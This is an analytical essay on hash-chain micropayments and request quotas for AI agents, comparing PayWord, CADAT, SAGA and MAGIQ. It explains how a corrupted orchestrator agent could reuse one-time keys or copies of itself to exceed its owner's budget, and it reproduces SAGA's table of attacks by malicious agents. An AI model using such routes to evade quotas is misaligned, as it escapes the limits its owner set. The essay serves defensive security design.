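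Alice can still overspend by signing a separate chain for every vendor. A 25-cent chain for each of 100 vendors adds up to $25, and no vendor can see the total. In PayWord, the broker can limit what a user spends per day with each vendor or across all of them. If Alice exceeds a limit, the broker may refuse to pay, and the vendors share the loss because they have already delivered the pages.

The broker can also publish a "hot list", which vendors download each morning, of users whose keys have been lost or whose accounts are in trouble. Rivest and Shamir describe an alternative based on a proposal by Silvio Micali. The broker makes a chain of 31 values, puts its root in Alice's certificate and sends her one more value each day while her account is in good standing. Vendors ask for the day's value before they accept her payments. The broker can therefore cut Alice off within a day by withholding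 the next value, but it still doesn't know how much she is spending that day.

Rivest and Shamir accept these gaps because the sums are tiny. In a shorter version of the paper, they say they aim to "keep honest people honest", as with newspaper vending machines. That standard is too low for a quota that protects private information, where even one extra request could do harm.

They also mention a stricter version in which users pay in advance and the broker signs every commitment. The broker can then refuse to sign once the commitments reach Alice's limit, but Alice has to contact the broker before buying from each new vendor. Anderson and colleagues get a similar result by reserving money. Before the German publisher delivers any pages, it asks its bank to authorise the full 37 marks for the chain of 100 coins. The customer cannot promise that money to another seller, even though she spends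 only 8.14 marks.

Their final version protects against a failure of these online checks. The customer needs a secret starting value for each chain, and the bank issues a limited supply of them. The bank can recompute the chain from the starting value, so it can also check the root if fraud becomes common. Anderson and colleagues conclude that "the global trust has to go somewhere", whether in a central service, tamper-resistant hardware or some combination of the two.

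Later work confirms that double spending is also a problem in systems that don't use hash chains. Hoepman (2008), in *Distributed Double Spending Prevention*, says that offline systems generally cannot prevent it without an extra assumption such as tamper-proof hardware. He proposes randomised checks that can stop anyone from spending a coin many times, though they may miss a few repeats. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Privacy-Preserving Digital Payment Systems* (2025) describes two common defences. Either a central service checks each token when the seller deposits it, or the system records payments on a public ledger where the seller can check them.

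Even a chain for a single vendor is safe only if that vendor keeps one set of records. Blaze, Ioannidis and Keromytis (2001), in *Offline Micropayments without Trusted Hardware*, point out that a merchant with many points of sale is open to double spending unless all of those points stay synchronised. An AI agent that runs as several copies under one name has the same weakness. If Bob ran five copies of his agent with separate counters, Alice's agent could use the same four tokens with each copy and make 20 requests instead of four.

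Blaze and colleagues accept some fraud and try to keep it small. They give each buyer credentials that last a day or two and limit what she can buy. A thief who stole her device might be able to buy a few newspapers from each vendor, so the total loss would depend on how many vendors the thief could find before the credentials expired.

Making a new chain for each vendor can also be inconvenient when most of the old one is unused. In 1997, Nguyen, Varadharajan and Mu's *Micro-Digital Money for Electronic Commerce* proposed "double-locked" chains so that a buyer could spend the rest of a chain with another vendor.

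### CADAT: delegating part of a chain

*Chained and Delegable Authorization Tokens*, by Navarro, Garcia and Ortega-Ruiz, describes CADAT, a 2004 system that uses hash chains to control access to services. A token might allow its holder to read one item in a news database. The holder can also pass the unused part of a chain to somebody else.

In their example, a news agency called AcmeNews lets Alice read nine items at any of its branches. The agency signs a certificate that contains Alice's name, a chain identifier and the number 10, with a wildcard where the root would go. Alice then makes a chain with s_10 as its root. The root counts towards the ten and she never spends the seed, so she has nine tokens, s_9 to s_1. To use the Antarctica branch, she signs a second certificate that names the branch and contains the root.

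The branch verifies both signatures and checks that the certificates have the same identifier and that Alice is not claiming more than ten values. It then hashes each token once, as in PayWord. Unlike in PayWord, the news agency sets the number of tokens, just as a principal sets an agent's quota.

Suppose Alice has spent s_9, s_8 and s_7 and wants her colleague Bob to have the other six tokens. She signs a certificate that names Bob and contains s_7, and sends him the seed privately. Bob computes s_6 and spends it at the branch, which checks that it hashes to s_7 and that Alice's certificate entitles him to use it. Bob can also compute the three tokens Alice has spent, but the certificate doesn't entitle him to use them.

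A branch can also pass on its role in serving a customer. If the Antarctica branch has received s_9 and s_8 and wants the zoology department to serve Alice next, it signs a certificate that names the department and contains s_8. The department then knows how far along the chain Alice is and will accept s_7. Alice does not have to sign anything new, and Navarro and colleagues suggest that organisations could subcontract services this way without involving the customer.

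In both cases, the original holder can still use what it has passed on. Alice knows the seed even after sending it to Bob, so she could spend s_6 at another branch while he spends it in Antarctica. The wildcard in the first certificate also means that the certificate isn't tied to one chain, so Alice could make a different chain for each branch under the same identifier and get nine items from each branch.

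Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that users may spend a token twice, and they expect AcmeNews to track spent tokens, for example through online notifications from its branches. To prevent double spending, however, a branch would have to wait for AcmeNews to reply before serving each request. If the branch only sent a notification, AcmeNews might not discover the reused token until after the branch had served the request.

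Alice and Bob also cannot use separate parts of the chain at one branch at the same time. If she kept s_6, s_5 and s_4 and gave him s_3, s_2 and s_1, the branch could compute all of her tokens as soon as he spent s_3, and would then have to reject them. A single chain can therefore pass from one holder to the next, but agents that draw on one budget at the same time need another arrangement.

Navarro and colleagues claim that hash chains make tokens fast to issue and verify, and that delegation makes the system more flexible. They implemented the certificate checks in Java with a few changes to an existing library, but report no timings and give no security proof.

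They also used CADAT for mobile agents, programs that move between host computers while working for their owner. A host can read the memory of any program it runs, so an agent that carried a signing key would expose it. In CADAT the agent carries neither keys nor tokens, so a host that took it over could not steal any from it. The owner releases one token to the host each time the agent needs a resource, and therefore has to be online for every request.

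## SAGA, 2025: a quota written into an access token

In CADAT, the news agency set the number of items and the customer's chain let each branch count them. SAGA sets a quota without a chain. The responder writes the limit into an access token, a credential that the initiator attaches to every request, and counts the requests itself. Syros and colleagues posted the design in April 2025 and presented a later version at NDSS, a computer security conference, in 2026.

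SAGA also changes who sets the limit. Bob decides how many requests Alice's agent can send to his agent, whereas in the earlier examples Alice decided how many requests her own agent could send.

### Registration and the contact policy

Both owners first register with the Provider, a central service that keeps a registry of users and agents. Bob submits his email address, a passphrase and a certificate that links his name to his public key. The Provider uses an outside identity service to confirm that he is a real person, so that agents cannot register other agents.

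Bob then registers his calendar agent with its name, device and network address, and generates three kinds of key pair for it. The first identifies the agent when it opens a connection over TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. The second is a longer-lasting "access control key". The third is a batch of one-time keys, each of which can start one access token. Bob signs the public keys and uploads them to the Provider, and his agent keeps the private keys. The Provider checks everything and returns its signature on the agent's record as proof of registration.

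Bob also uploads a contact policy. Each rule in it has a pattern and a budget, which is the number of one-time keys that the Provider may give to an agent whose name matches. Syros and colleagues include these three rules in an example:

| Pattern | Budget of one-time keys |
|---|---|
| `alice@company.com:calendar_agent` | 15 |
| `*@company.com:calendar_agent` | 10 |
| `*@company.com:*` | 25 |

Alice's calendar agent matches all three rules, and the most specific one applies, so it can have 15 keys. A colleague's calendar agent can have 10, and the colleague's email agent can have 25. The Provider refuses any agent that matches no rule, and Bob can block a particular agent by giving it a budget of −1.

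The Provider keeps a separate count for each pair of agents, so the last rule limits each of the company's agents but not the company as a whole. A hundred email agents could have 25 keys each, and only the size of Bob's batch limits their total. If they use up the batch, nobody else can obtain a new access token for Bob's agent until he uploads more keys.

### From a one-time key to an access token

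Alice's agent gets access to Bob's in five steps:

1. Alice's agent asks the Provider for permission to contact Bob's agent. The Provider checks Bob's policy and the number of keys left. It returns the address and public keys of Bob's agent with a single one-time key, and lowers the count by one.
2. Alice's agent checks Bob's signatures and opens a TLS connection to his agent. It sends the one-time key and its own proof of registration.
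3. Bob's agent checks both, and the two agents compute a shared secret key.
4. Bob's agent creates the access token. It contains a random number, the times of issue and expiry, the maximum number of requests (Q_max) and the public access control key of Alice's agent. Bob's agent encrypts the token with the shared key, keeps a copy and sends it to Alice's agent.
5. Alice's agent attaches the token to each request. Bob's agent checks that it issued the token to Alice's agent, that the token has not expired and that it has requests left.

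The shared key in step 3 comes from a Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties arrive at the same secret while showing each other only public values. In a toy version, the public half of a key is the remainder when 2 raised to the power of the private half is divided by 29. Suppose Bob's agent has a one-time key with the private half 9. Since 2^9 is 512, the public half is 19. If the access control key of Alice's agent has the private half 5, its public half is 3. Alice's agent computes 19^5, Bob's agent computes 3^9, and both get a remainder of 21 after dividing by 29. With keys of realistic size, nobody who sees only the public halves can feasibly find the shared value on an ordinary computer. SAGA uses an elliptic-curve version of this exchange and derives the encryption key from the result.

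Alice's agent also has the shared key, so encrypting the token does not prevent it from changing the limit. It could encrypt its own token with a Q_max of 1,000. Bob's agent therefore has to compare each token it receives with the copy it kept.

SAGA can also carry messages in Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for communication between agents. The SAGA software checks the access token before passing a message on, so a request over the limit never reaches the part of Bob's agent that would act on it.

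### Who keeps count

The Provider counts one-time keys, and Bob's agent counts the requests made with each access token. With a budget of 15 keys and a Q_max of ten, Alice's agent can send at most 150 requests before Bob renews the budget. For a quota of exactly four requests, Bob would need a budget of one key and a Q_max of four. Alice's agent may be able to send fewer requests than the maximum, because both agents discard the token when they consider the task complete, even if it has requests left.

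Alice's agent sends the same token with every request. The token doesn't show how often the agent has used it, so the limit depends on the tally that Bob's agent keeps. Q_max is also unsigned. Bob signs the one-time keys, but his agent fills in the limit later, under a key it shares with Alice's agent. An outsider therefore could not verify the limit or the count, whereas a signed hash chain would let them verify both.

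The policy applies only to incoming requests. Replies from Bob's agent do not count towards any limit that Alice can set. To start a conversation, Bob's agent needs a one-time key under Alice's policy. Alice also cannot limit the requests her own agent sends. If an adversary takes over her agent, the number of requests it can make depends on what other owners have allowed, and Alice's main remedy is to deactivate the agent.

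### Choosing Q_max

A larger Q_max means fewer trips to the Provider. Syros and colleagues calculate the time that SAGA adds to m requests as

(r + t) × ⌈m / Q_max⌉

Here r is the time a message takes to reach the Provider and come back, and t is the time for the cryptographic work, which they measured at 7 milliseconds. The brackets mean rounding up, since the agents need a whole number of tokens. Suppose r is 93 milliseconds, so that each new token takes a tenth of a second, and Alice's agent sends 100 requests:

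| Q_max | Trips to the Provider | Total time added | Time added per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 seconds | 100 milliseconds |
| 5 | 20 | 2 seconds | 20 milliseconds |
| 10 | 10 | 1 second | 10 milliseconds |
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 seconds | 1 millisecond |

Most of the saving comes from the first few requests per token. Raising Q_max from one to ten saves 90 milliseconds per request, and raising it from ten to 100 saves only nine more. Syros and colleagues estimate that, with the Provider on the US west coast, the added time is typically below 25 milliseconds per request once a token covers four or five requests.

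The risk, however, grows in proportion to Q_max. An adversary who takes over Alice's agent just after it receives a token can send Q_max requests without contacting the Provider. The adversary also has the agent's keys, so it can then keep asking for one-time keys until the budget runs out. The Provider gives out only one key at a time, so it checks Bob's policy again before each new token. If Bob notices the abuse and blocks Alice's agent, the Provider refuses the next key request.

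Two settings with the same total can therefore carry different risks. Bob could allow 150 requests as 15 keys with a Q_max of ten, or as one key with a Q_max of 150. If he blocks Alice's agent at the Provider while it is using its first token, the adversary can make at most ten requests under the first setting but up to 150 under the second. Syros and colleagues say that removing an agent from the contact list also ends its existing access. But Bob's agent checks tokens without asking the Provider, so it would have to learn of the change before it could end that access.

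The expiry time limits an agent that sends requests slowly. In *Securing Agentic AI Systems*, a talk about the later version of SAGA, Nita-Rotaru (2025) describes one token per request as very secure but hard to scale, and mentions lifetimes of minutes, hours or days as alternatives. She also presents measurements of the computation that short lifetimes require. An agent that renews one-minute tokens with 100 other agents all day needs 144,000 tokens, and deriving them takes just under 400 seconds of computation. Generating 1,000 one-time keys every five minutes for eight hours takes the user's computer less than ten seconds.

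Agents with short-lived tokens contact the Provider more often, which increases its load. To handle this, Syros and colleagues split the Provider's registry across several groups of servers, each of which keeps working if some of its machines fail. They estimate that seven groups can support about 270 million agents, and more if tokens last longer.

### Attacks that SAGA blocks and attacks that it only limits

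Syros and colleagues consider adversaries who can register malicious agents and perhaps persuade users to add them to a contact policy. These adversaries can also compromise a legitimate agent, make an agent copy itself without registering the copy, or share an agent's keys and tokens with another agent. Finally, they can attempt a Sybil attack, in which one adversary operates under many identities.

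The researchers built eight attacks from these capabilities and ran them against SAGA:

| What the malicious agent does | Result |
|---|---|
| Connects without valid TLS credentials | The responder rejects the connection |
| Connects without a one-time key or access token | The responder ends the session |
| Presents an expired or used-up token | The responder closes the connection |
| Presents another agent's proof of registration | The signature check fails |
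| Presents a token that the responder issued to another agent | The key in the token does not match |
| Tries to reach an agent whose policy excludes it | The Provider issues no one-time key |
| Tries to register copies of itself | The Provider's check for a human user fails |
| Sends hostile requests with a valid token | The requests succeed until the token runs out or expires |

The quota is the main defence only in the last case, where it limits the damage but does not prevent it. A compromised agent can use up its existing tokens and contact every agent that would have accepted it before it was compromised.

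Copied agents and shared keys also get past the identity checks. The token that Bob's agent issues to Alice's agent contains the public key of Alice's agent, so a stolen token is useless by itself. But if Alice's agent is corrupted and hands over its private keys with the token, the recipient can pose as Alice's agent. SAGA cannot tell the two apart, but they share one quota. If the token has four requests left, Bob's agent will accept four in total, however many copies send them.

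SAGA handles Sybil attacks by tying every agent to a verified person at registration. This makes false identities hard to create, but one person can still register several agents. If a contact policy has a wildcard rule that covers all of that person's agents, each one gets its own budget.

Syros and colleagues say that SAGA does not aim to defend against prompt injection, in which hostile text misleads a language model into following an attacker's instructions. Nita-Rotaru adds that SAGA does not try to control what an agent's code does.

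### What the proofs cover

The NDSS version adds formal proofs. Syros and colleagues modelled the protocol in Verifpal and ProVerif, two programs that analyse cryptographic protocols. The attacker in these models controls the network and can read, block, change, reorder, replay and invent messages. ProVerif treats encryption and signatures as unbreakable, so its proofs concern how the protocol combines them.

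Nita-Rotaru describes three properties that the ProVerif model covers: attackers cannot learn the access token, agents and the Provider can authenticate their communication with each other, and so can any two agents. None of them concerns the number of requests. If a fault stopped Bob's agent from lowering its counter, the agent could still keep the token secret and authenticate every message while accepting far more than Q_max requests.

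The proofs also assume that the Provider enforces the contact policy correctly. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) shows how a compromised Provider could break that assumption, for example by giving an agent more one-time keys than its budget allows.

### Speed on three tasks

Syros and colleagues tested SAGA with agents they wrote for three tasks. Two calendar agents found a free time and scheduled a meeting. Email agents picked out messages about expenses and worked together on an expense report. Writing agents with different expertise wrote a blog post. The calendar and email agents used OpenAI models over the internet, and the writing agents used the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model on the researchers' own hardware.

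The timings assume one agent in Asia, the other in Europe, the Provider on the US west coast, and a Q_max of ten. The researchers used existing measurements of internet traffic between regions to estimate the delay in reaching the Provider.

| Task | Model | Model time (seconds) | Network time without SAGA (seconds) | Time added by SAGA (seconds) | SAGA's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
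| Calendar | GPT-4.1-mini | 50.001 | 0.791 | 0.165 | 0.3% |
| Email | GPT-4.1 | 26.862 | 1.319 | 0.165 | 0.6% |
| Writing | Qwen-2.5 | 363.563 | 1.319 | 0.165 | 0.05% |

All the agents completed their tasks. SAGA's share of the time is small mainly because the language models are slow. The email task took 43.7 seconds of model time with Qwen-2.5 and 26.9 with GPT-4.1, a difference about 100 times the time SAGA added. SAGA's share would be higher with faster models. It would also be higher for a task with many agents, because the initiator needs a separate one-time key and access token for each responder.

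### What MAGIQ's designers found missing

Avizheh and colleagues, two of whom also worked on SAGA, point out that it has no security model for defining and enforcing policies. Such a model would define exactly what it means for agents to stay within their owners' limits, so that someone could prove that the protocol keeps them there. The ProVerif proofs show that the messages carrying a quota are protected, but not that the agents obey the quota.

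SAGA's other shortcoming is that its public-key cryptography would not withstand a large quantum computer. Such a computer could use Shor's algorithm to recover private keys from SAGA's public keys. An attacker could then compute the shared key that encrypts an access token, or forge Bob's signature on new one-time keys. Draft NIST guidance recommends phasing out these kinds of cryptography by 2030 and ending their use by 2035.

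SAGA's designers could replace each algorithm with one that resists quantum attacks. Avizheh and colleagues argue that this would add considerable computation and communication, and that SAGA would still have the same limited policies and no proof that agents follow them.

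## One budget over several agents

MAGIQ counts messages with a hash chain that the agent builds and its owner signs. Each chain limits what the agent can send to one other agent in one session, but many tasks involve more than two agents. Suppose Alice asks her agent to arrange a workshop with Bob, Carol and Dave, and allows it 60 requests in total to their agents. Avizheh and colleagues call an agent in this position the orchestrator. Bob's agent can count the requests it receives, but it never sees the requests to Carol's and Dave's agents, which also count toward the 60.

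Avizheh and colleagues want each responder to detect an overrun without contacting the other responders or knowing what the orchestrator has sent them.

### Why a single chain fails

Suppose Alice signed one chain of 60, with root s_60, for use with all three responders. Her agent sends Bob's agent ten requests, which use up s_59 to s_50, and then sends s_49 to Carol's agent. Carol's agent has only the root. It can hash s_49 eleven times to reach s_60, but it cannot tell whether another responder received the ten tokens in between.

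A corrupted orchestrator could exploit this by starting again at s_59 with each responder. Each of the three would then accept 60 requests, for a total of 180. To prevent this, each responder would have to know which tokens the others had already received. Avizheh and colleagues reject the single chain for this reason, and add that passing on the history would make communication grow with the number of requests.

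### A plan fixed in advance

Alice could instead use a separate chain for each responder, as a PayWord buyer does for each vendor, but she would then have to sign every chain. For payments, *PayTree* (Jutla and Yung, 1996) spreads the work of one signature over any number of merchants, although the scheme depends on assumptions about how far the merchants can be trusted.

MAGIQ uses a Merkle tree, which lets one signature cover many values. Suppose the orchestrator has made four chains, with roots a, b, c and d. Alice's software hashes the roots in pairs and then hashes the two results together:

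p = H(a, b)
q = H(c, d)
top = H(p, q)

Alice signs only the top. To show Carol's agent that c is in the tree, the orchestrator sends it c, d and p. Carol's agent computes H(c, d) to get q, then H(p, q), and compares the result with the signed top. The two extra values, d and p, are the Merkle proof. Doubling the number of roots adds only one hash to the proof, so a tree of 1,024 roots needs proofs of ten hashes.

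If the orchestrator knows from the start which agents it will contact, MAGIQ works as follows:

1. Alice divides her total into m chains of length n, so that m × n is the total. There must be at least one chain for each responder.
2. Her agent plans the task and assigns every chain to a responder. It includes that responder's identity, a session number and the step number in each hash.
3. The agent sends the m roots to Alice's software, which builds the Merkle tree and signs the top together with n.
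4. When the agent opens a session with Bob's agent, it sends the signed top, the root of one of Bob's chains, the Merkle proof and the first token.
5. Bob's agent verifies the signature and the proof, and checks that the token hashes to the root. It then sets its counter to n and subtracts one.

Each later request needs only the next token. If Bob's agent has more than one chain, the orchestrator opens the next chain with a new root and proof.

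A corrupted orchestrator cannot use one of Bob's chains with Carol's agent, because every hash in the chain includes the identity of Bob's agent.

Alice's software must still count the roots before signing. The signature covers n but not m, and each responder sees only its own part of the tree. If the orchestrator submitted 24 roots for chains of five and the software signed them all, the agent would have 120 requests instead of 60, and no responder could tell.

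### Dividing 60 requests

Alice can divide her 60 requests into three chains of 20 or twelve chains of five. Suppose her agent expects to need 55 requests, most of them to Bob's agent:

| Responder | Requests needed | Tokens with 3 chains of 20 | Tokens with 12 chains of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's agent | 32 | 20 | 35 (7 chains) |
| Carol's agent | 14 | 20 | 15 (3 chains) |
| Dave's agent | 9 | 20 | 10 (2 chains) |
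| Total | 55 | 60 | 60 |

With three chains of 20 tokens, each responder has to get exactly one chain. The orchestrator runs out of tokens for Bob's agent with 12 requests still to send, while 17 tokens for the other two responders go unused. With twelve chains of five, it can send all 55 requests and has five tokens left over.

Shorter chains need more proofs, and each proof is longer. A tree with three roots, padded to four, needs a proof of two hashes (64 bytes) per chain, so opening all three chains takes 192 bytes of proofs. A tree with twelve roots, padded to 16, needs a proof of four hashes (128 bytes) per chain, or 1,536 bytes for all twelve. Both totals are small compared with the roughly 89 kilobytes that MAGIQ's agents exchange to set up a single session, so Alice has little reason to choose long chains.

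At the extreme, she could have 60 chains of one token each. Rounding would then waste nothing, but every request would need its own proof of six hashes, and the proofs would total 11,520 bytes.

Short chains do not help if the forecast is wrong. Suppose Bob's agent turns out to need 40 requests. The orchestrator cannot transfer Carol's unused tokens to it, because their chains contain the identity of Carol's agent. Alice could sign another chain for Bob's agent, but Carol's agent would still accept the old tokens. A corrupted orchestrator could then use both sets of tokens and exceed the budget of 60.

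### A plan made along the way

An orchestrator often cannot know in advance which agents it will need. For example, Bob's agent might reply that Erin's agent handles room bookings. Alice's agent could not have already made a chain for Erin's agent, because it needs that agent's identity to compute every hash. It could ask Alice to sign a new tree whenever it discovers another responder, but Avizheh and colleagues consider this inefficient because the agent would have to interact with the user too often.

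Avizheh and colleagues use one-time signatures instead. A one-time key pair can safely sign only one message. In Lamport's scheme, from the 1970s, the private key is 256 pairs of random numbers and the public key is the hash of each number. The signer hashes the message to get 256 bits and reveals one number from each pair, the first if the corresponding bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. The verifier hashes the revealed numbers and compares them with the public key. Avizheh and colleagues also mention WOTS+, another one-time scheme built from hashes.

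For a budget of 60, Alice's software might make twelve one-time key pairs. It builds a Merkle tree over the public keys instead of the chain roots, and signs the top together with the chain length of five. It then gives the orchestrator the tree, the signature and all twelve private keys.

When the orchestrator needs Erin's agent, it makes a chain of five for that agent and signs the root with a key it has not used before. Erin's agent checks four things:

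- Alice's signature on the top and the chain length is valid.
- The Merkle proof shows that the one-time public key is in the tree.
- The one-time signature on the chain's root is valid.
- The first token hashes to the root.

If all four checks pass, Erin's agent counts down from five. Alice signs only once, even if the plan changes. The orchestrator can also use its remaining keys with any responder, so a poor forecast no longer leaves unused tokens tied to the wrong one. If Bob's agent needs 40 requests, the orchestrator can give it eight chains.

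### One key for two responders

The total of 60 now depends on each key signing only one root. Avizheh and colleagues assume "secure state management" to prevent reuse, so something must keep a reliable record of the keys already used. An honest orchestrator can keep that record itself, but a corrupted one has the private keys and can ignore the record and reuse them.

Suppose Alice's agent signs a root for Bob's agent with key 1, then signs a different root for Erin's agent with the same key. Alice's signature is genuine, key 1 is in the tree, both one-time signatures are valid, and both first tokens hash correctly. Bob's and Erin's agents therefore each accept five requests, although the key was meant to allow only five in total. Neither can detect the reuse unless they compare the keys they have received.

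With all twelve keys, the orchestrator could send 60 requests to Bob's agent and another 60 to Erin's. Each additional responder could accept 60 more, subject to any limits set by its owner and by MAGIQ's Provider, a central registry like SAGA's. A responder could accept even more if it kept no record of the keys it had seen, because the orchestrator could sign several chains for it with one key. The four checks do not include such a record, so each responder should keep one. Even then, Alice's limit would be 60 per responder instead of 60 in total.

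This attack is an inference from the published protocol, and Avizheh and colleagues do not describe it. It resembles double spending in PayWord, where separate vendors cannot see a buyer's total spending. The fixed plan prevents it because Alice signs the chain roots, and each root works with only one responder. In the flexible plan she signs keys, which can be used to sign roots for any responder.

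The usual warning against reusing a one-time key concerns an outside attacker. *Hash-based Signatures* (Wiggers, 2026) explains that if a key signs two different messages, an attacker who obtains both signatures can feasibly forge others. In Lamport's scheme, for instance, the two signatures reveal both numbers of a pair wherever the message hashes differ. A corrupted orchestrator already has the private key, so it doesn't need to forge anything.

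Reuse can also happen by accident. Wiggers points out that copying a virtual machine, or splitting a running program into two processes, can leave two signers with the same record of unused keys. If Alice ran two copies of her agent, both might sign with key 1 and exceed her budget. She could prevent this by giving each copy different keys, for example six each.

NIST's *Stateful Hash-Based Signatures* recommends signature schemes that depend on such records only where the use of the private key can be carefully controlled. NIST's standard for them, SP 800-208, requires hardware modules to generate the keys and signatures, and restricts the export of private keys. Moody (2024) reports in *Update on SP 800-208* that some in industry objected to the export restriction and that NIST held public discussions about the options. The standard covers complete signature schemes such as XMSS, so it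 may not apply directly to MAGIQ's delegated keys. But MAGIQ gives those keys to an agent that reads messages from strangers, so their use is far from carefully controlled.

### What the security proof says about reuse

Avizheh and colleagues do consider corrupted orchestrators. Their proofs compare the real protocol with an ideal version in which an incorruptible party handles all the messages. For the flexible plan, that party keeps one counter for the whole task and one for each responder. The real protocol has no such party, and Bob's and Erin's agents have only their own counters. The ideal version can therefore stop at a total that the real responders cannot see.

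The published proof does not show whether the flexible plan can match the ideal version. Avizheh and colleagues say their analysis extends to the flexible plan but leave the complete proof to a fuller version of the paper. Their proof for the fixed plan treats a corrupted orchestrator's sessions one at a time and does not show how the total stays within the limit. It also omits the case where the orchestrator and only some of the responders are corrupted.

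The ideal version also allows an adversary to replace the policy of a corrupted agent. Read literally, this would let a corrupted orchestrator raise its own total from 60 to 120, so a proof that the real protocol matched the ideal one would not guarantee Alice's original limit. A real orchestrator that sent 120 requests might be consistent with such a theorem and still contradict the paper's claim that MAGIQ enforces the budgets users set.

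The flexible plan could still work if the assumption of secure state management meant that even a corrupted orchestrator cannot reuse a key. Something outside the orchestrator's control would then have to enforce the rule, such as a hardware module that signs only once with each key. Wiggers recommends dedicated hardware partly because it can provide counters that nobody can wind back. The responders' checks alone do not stop a corrupted orchestrator from reusing a key.

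### Two ways to enforce the total

The responders could share a record of used keys. Before accepting a chain, Erin's agent would look up the key and refuse the chain if another responder had already registered that key. The lookup and registration would have to happen in one step. Otherwise, two responders checking the same key at the same moment could both find it unused and accept the chain.

MAGIQ's Provider could keep this record, since the orchestrator already needs its permission to open each session. The Provider could register a one-time key at that point and include it in the permission it signs for Erin's agent. The first chain in a session would then need no extra trip, but each further chain would need one. If a trip took a tenth of a second, as in the SAGA example, checking twelve chains separately would take 1.2 seconds, and checking three would take 0.3 seconds. Longer chains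 would therefore have an advantage that they lack in the fixed plan. The responders would also have to trust the Provider's record, and could not safely accept new chains while it was unavailable.

A record that responders update only after serving requests would add less overhead, but it would detect reuse without preventing it. Wiggers notes that anyone with access to all of a signer's signatures can easily see whether the signer has used a key twice. *Certificate Transparency*, a system of public logs for website certificates, is one such collection. *Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets* (2026) takes a similar approach to delegated payment tokens, proving that a double-spend identifies the account that withdrew the token. In MAGIQ, two signatures by one key on different roots would be evidence against Alice's side. They would not show whether Alice or her agent was responsible, because her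 software made the keys and could have kept copies. The evidence also could not undo a disclosure of private information.

Alternatively, Alice's software could sign a chain for each responder when the orchestrator finds it needs one. The software would keep a running total and stop signing once the chains added up to 60. It could also sign chains of different lengths, such as 32, 14 and 9, so that no requests were lost to rounding. But it would have to count every signed token as spent, because it could not stop a responder from accepting the unused ones.

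This is close to the approach that Avizheh and colleagues reject as inefficient, but it takes little computation. In their tests, with the user's software and the agent on the same device, the user's part in setting up a session took 1.55 milliseconds, so twelve such steps would take about 19 milliseconds. The larger drawback is that Alice's software must be reachable throughout the task. If she wanted to approve each responder personally, the agent would also have to wait for her.

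Signing more often also uses up Alice's main key sooner, because an XMSS key can sign only a limited number of messages. With the settings that Avizheh and colleagues tested, the limit is 65,536, which is enough for 65,536 tasks at one signature per task but only 5,461 at twelve.

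## Where the quota fails and what other designs offer

MAGIQ, by Avizheh and colleagues, would still enforce its quotas without the hash chains, because the responder keeps an ordinary counter for each session and refuses further messages when it reaches zero. Every message after the opening exchange also carries an HMAC tag, which lets the responder verify that it came from the other agent in the session.

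### The chain and a plain counter

Without a chain, Alice would sign only her quota of four and the session it applies to. Each request would carry its number, from 1 to 4, and an HMAC tag over the number and the content. Bob's agent would check the tag and confirm that the number is one higher than the last.

| Event | With a plain counter | With a hash chain |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's agent sends a fifth request | Bob's agent refuses it | Bob's agent refuses it |
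| Alice's agent claims a quota of 40 | Alice's signature does not match | Alice's signature does not match |
| An outsider resends an old request | The number is out of date | The token is out of date |
| Bob's agent stops counting | The limit fails | The limit fails |
| Bob's agent receives two requests and claims three | Nobody can disprove the claim | Bob's agent cannot produce the third token |

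Only the last row differs, because Bob's agent could make a third HMAC tag itself.

Alice's agent could provide the same evidence by signing every request and its number. Bob's agent would need to keep only the latest signed request, so this record would be compact too. But MAGIQ's agents identify themselves with XMSS keys, which produce large signatures and can make only a limited number of them. With the settings Avizheh and colleagues tested, a signature takes up about 2.7 kilobytes, compared with 32 bytes for a chain token. An agent that signed 100 messages an hour would reach its key's limit of 65,536 signatures in 27 days, and making a new key took about 36 seconds. Handling a message with its token and tag took each agent 0.03 milliseconds.

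The saving is smaller with other signature schemes. Ed25519, a common scheme, has 64-byte signatures and no limit on their number, but a large quantum computer could break it. ML-DSA, which MAGIQ already uses for its encrypted connections, resists quantum attacks and also has no such limit, although its signatures are about 3.3 kilobytes. Making either kind of signature would add little time compared with the 7 to 31 seconds that recent language models took per task when Avizheh and colleagues tested MAGIQ with pairs of agents.

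Evidence of the count is most useful when someone pays by the count. *SpexPay* (2026) uses a hash chain to charge for radio spectrum. The user releases one token per interval of use, and the band manager, who is owed the money, stores only the latest token. The system's payment contract calculates the bill from that token, much as PayWord's broker does.

A correct total may not settle a billing dispute. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Did My Tokens Go?* that a bill for language-model use can count one genuine receipt twice and omit another, or attach a valid receipt to the wrong job. A hash chain prevents double counting, since each token has one position, but it does not connect a token to a particular job. In their system, the parties jointly sign records that link the intended call, its dispatch and its acceptance. This takes 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request,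 which is far longer than computing a hash but short compared with a typical model call.

*Bajillion* (O'Grady and Policharla, 2026) describes a newer payment system for agents that doesn't use chains. The buyer signs each payment request, and an operator promises the seller the money. The operator periodically posts the net result of all payments to a public ledger. The operator can leave out a payment but cannot charge a buyer more than she signed for, and a seller can prove that the operator broke a promise. One operator can settle with many sellers, whereas a PayWord buyer needs a separate chain for each seller.

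If Alice only wants to protect her agent from overuse, and nobody will bill her or audit the count, a plain counter is enough.

### When both agents are corrupted

In MAGIQ, each agent has its own quota and chain, and each checks the other's. If Alice allows her agent 20 messages in a session and Bob allows his 12, the limit for the session is 12. Avizheh and colleagues guarantee this limit only if at least one of the agents is honest, since two corrupted agents can skip the checks.

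The Provider cannot enforce the limit on the agents' behalf. It counts the sessions two agents open, but once Alice's agent has the address of Bob's, the two can keep talking without asking for another session. The session's time limit doesn't stop them either, because the agents enforce it themselves.

This matters less than it may seem, because a quota mainly protects an honest agent from a corrupted one. An adversary who controls Bob's agent can already read Bob's calendar and doesn't need Alice's agent to ask for it. The two agents could still run up large bills by talking to each other, so Alice and Bob need spending limits that their agents cannot change, such as those a model provider enforces.

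A verifier can also keep working correctly when the agent's language model is misled. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) separates an agent's inference layer, which runs the model, from its infrastructure layer, which sends messages and enforces security rules. If Bob's counter runs in the infrastructure layer, hostile text can change what his model writes without changing the count. MAGIQ's security model doesn't separate these layers, and an adversary who corrupts an agent gets its keys and everything it has stored.

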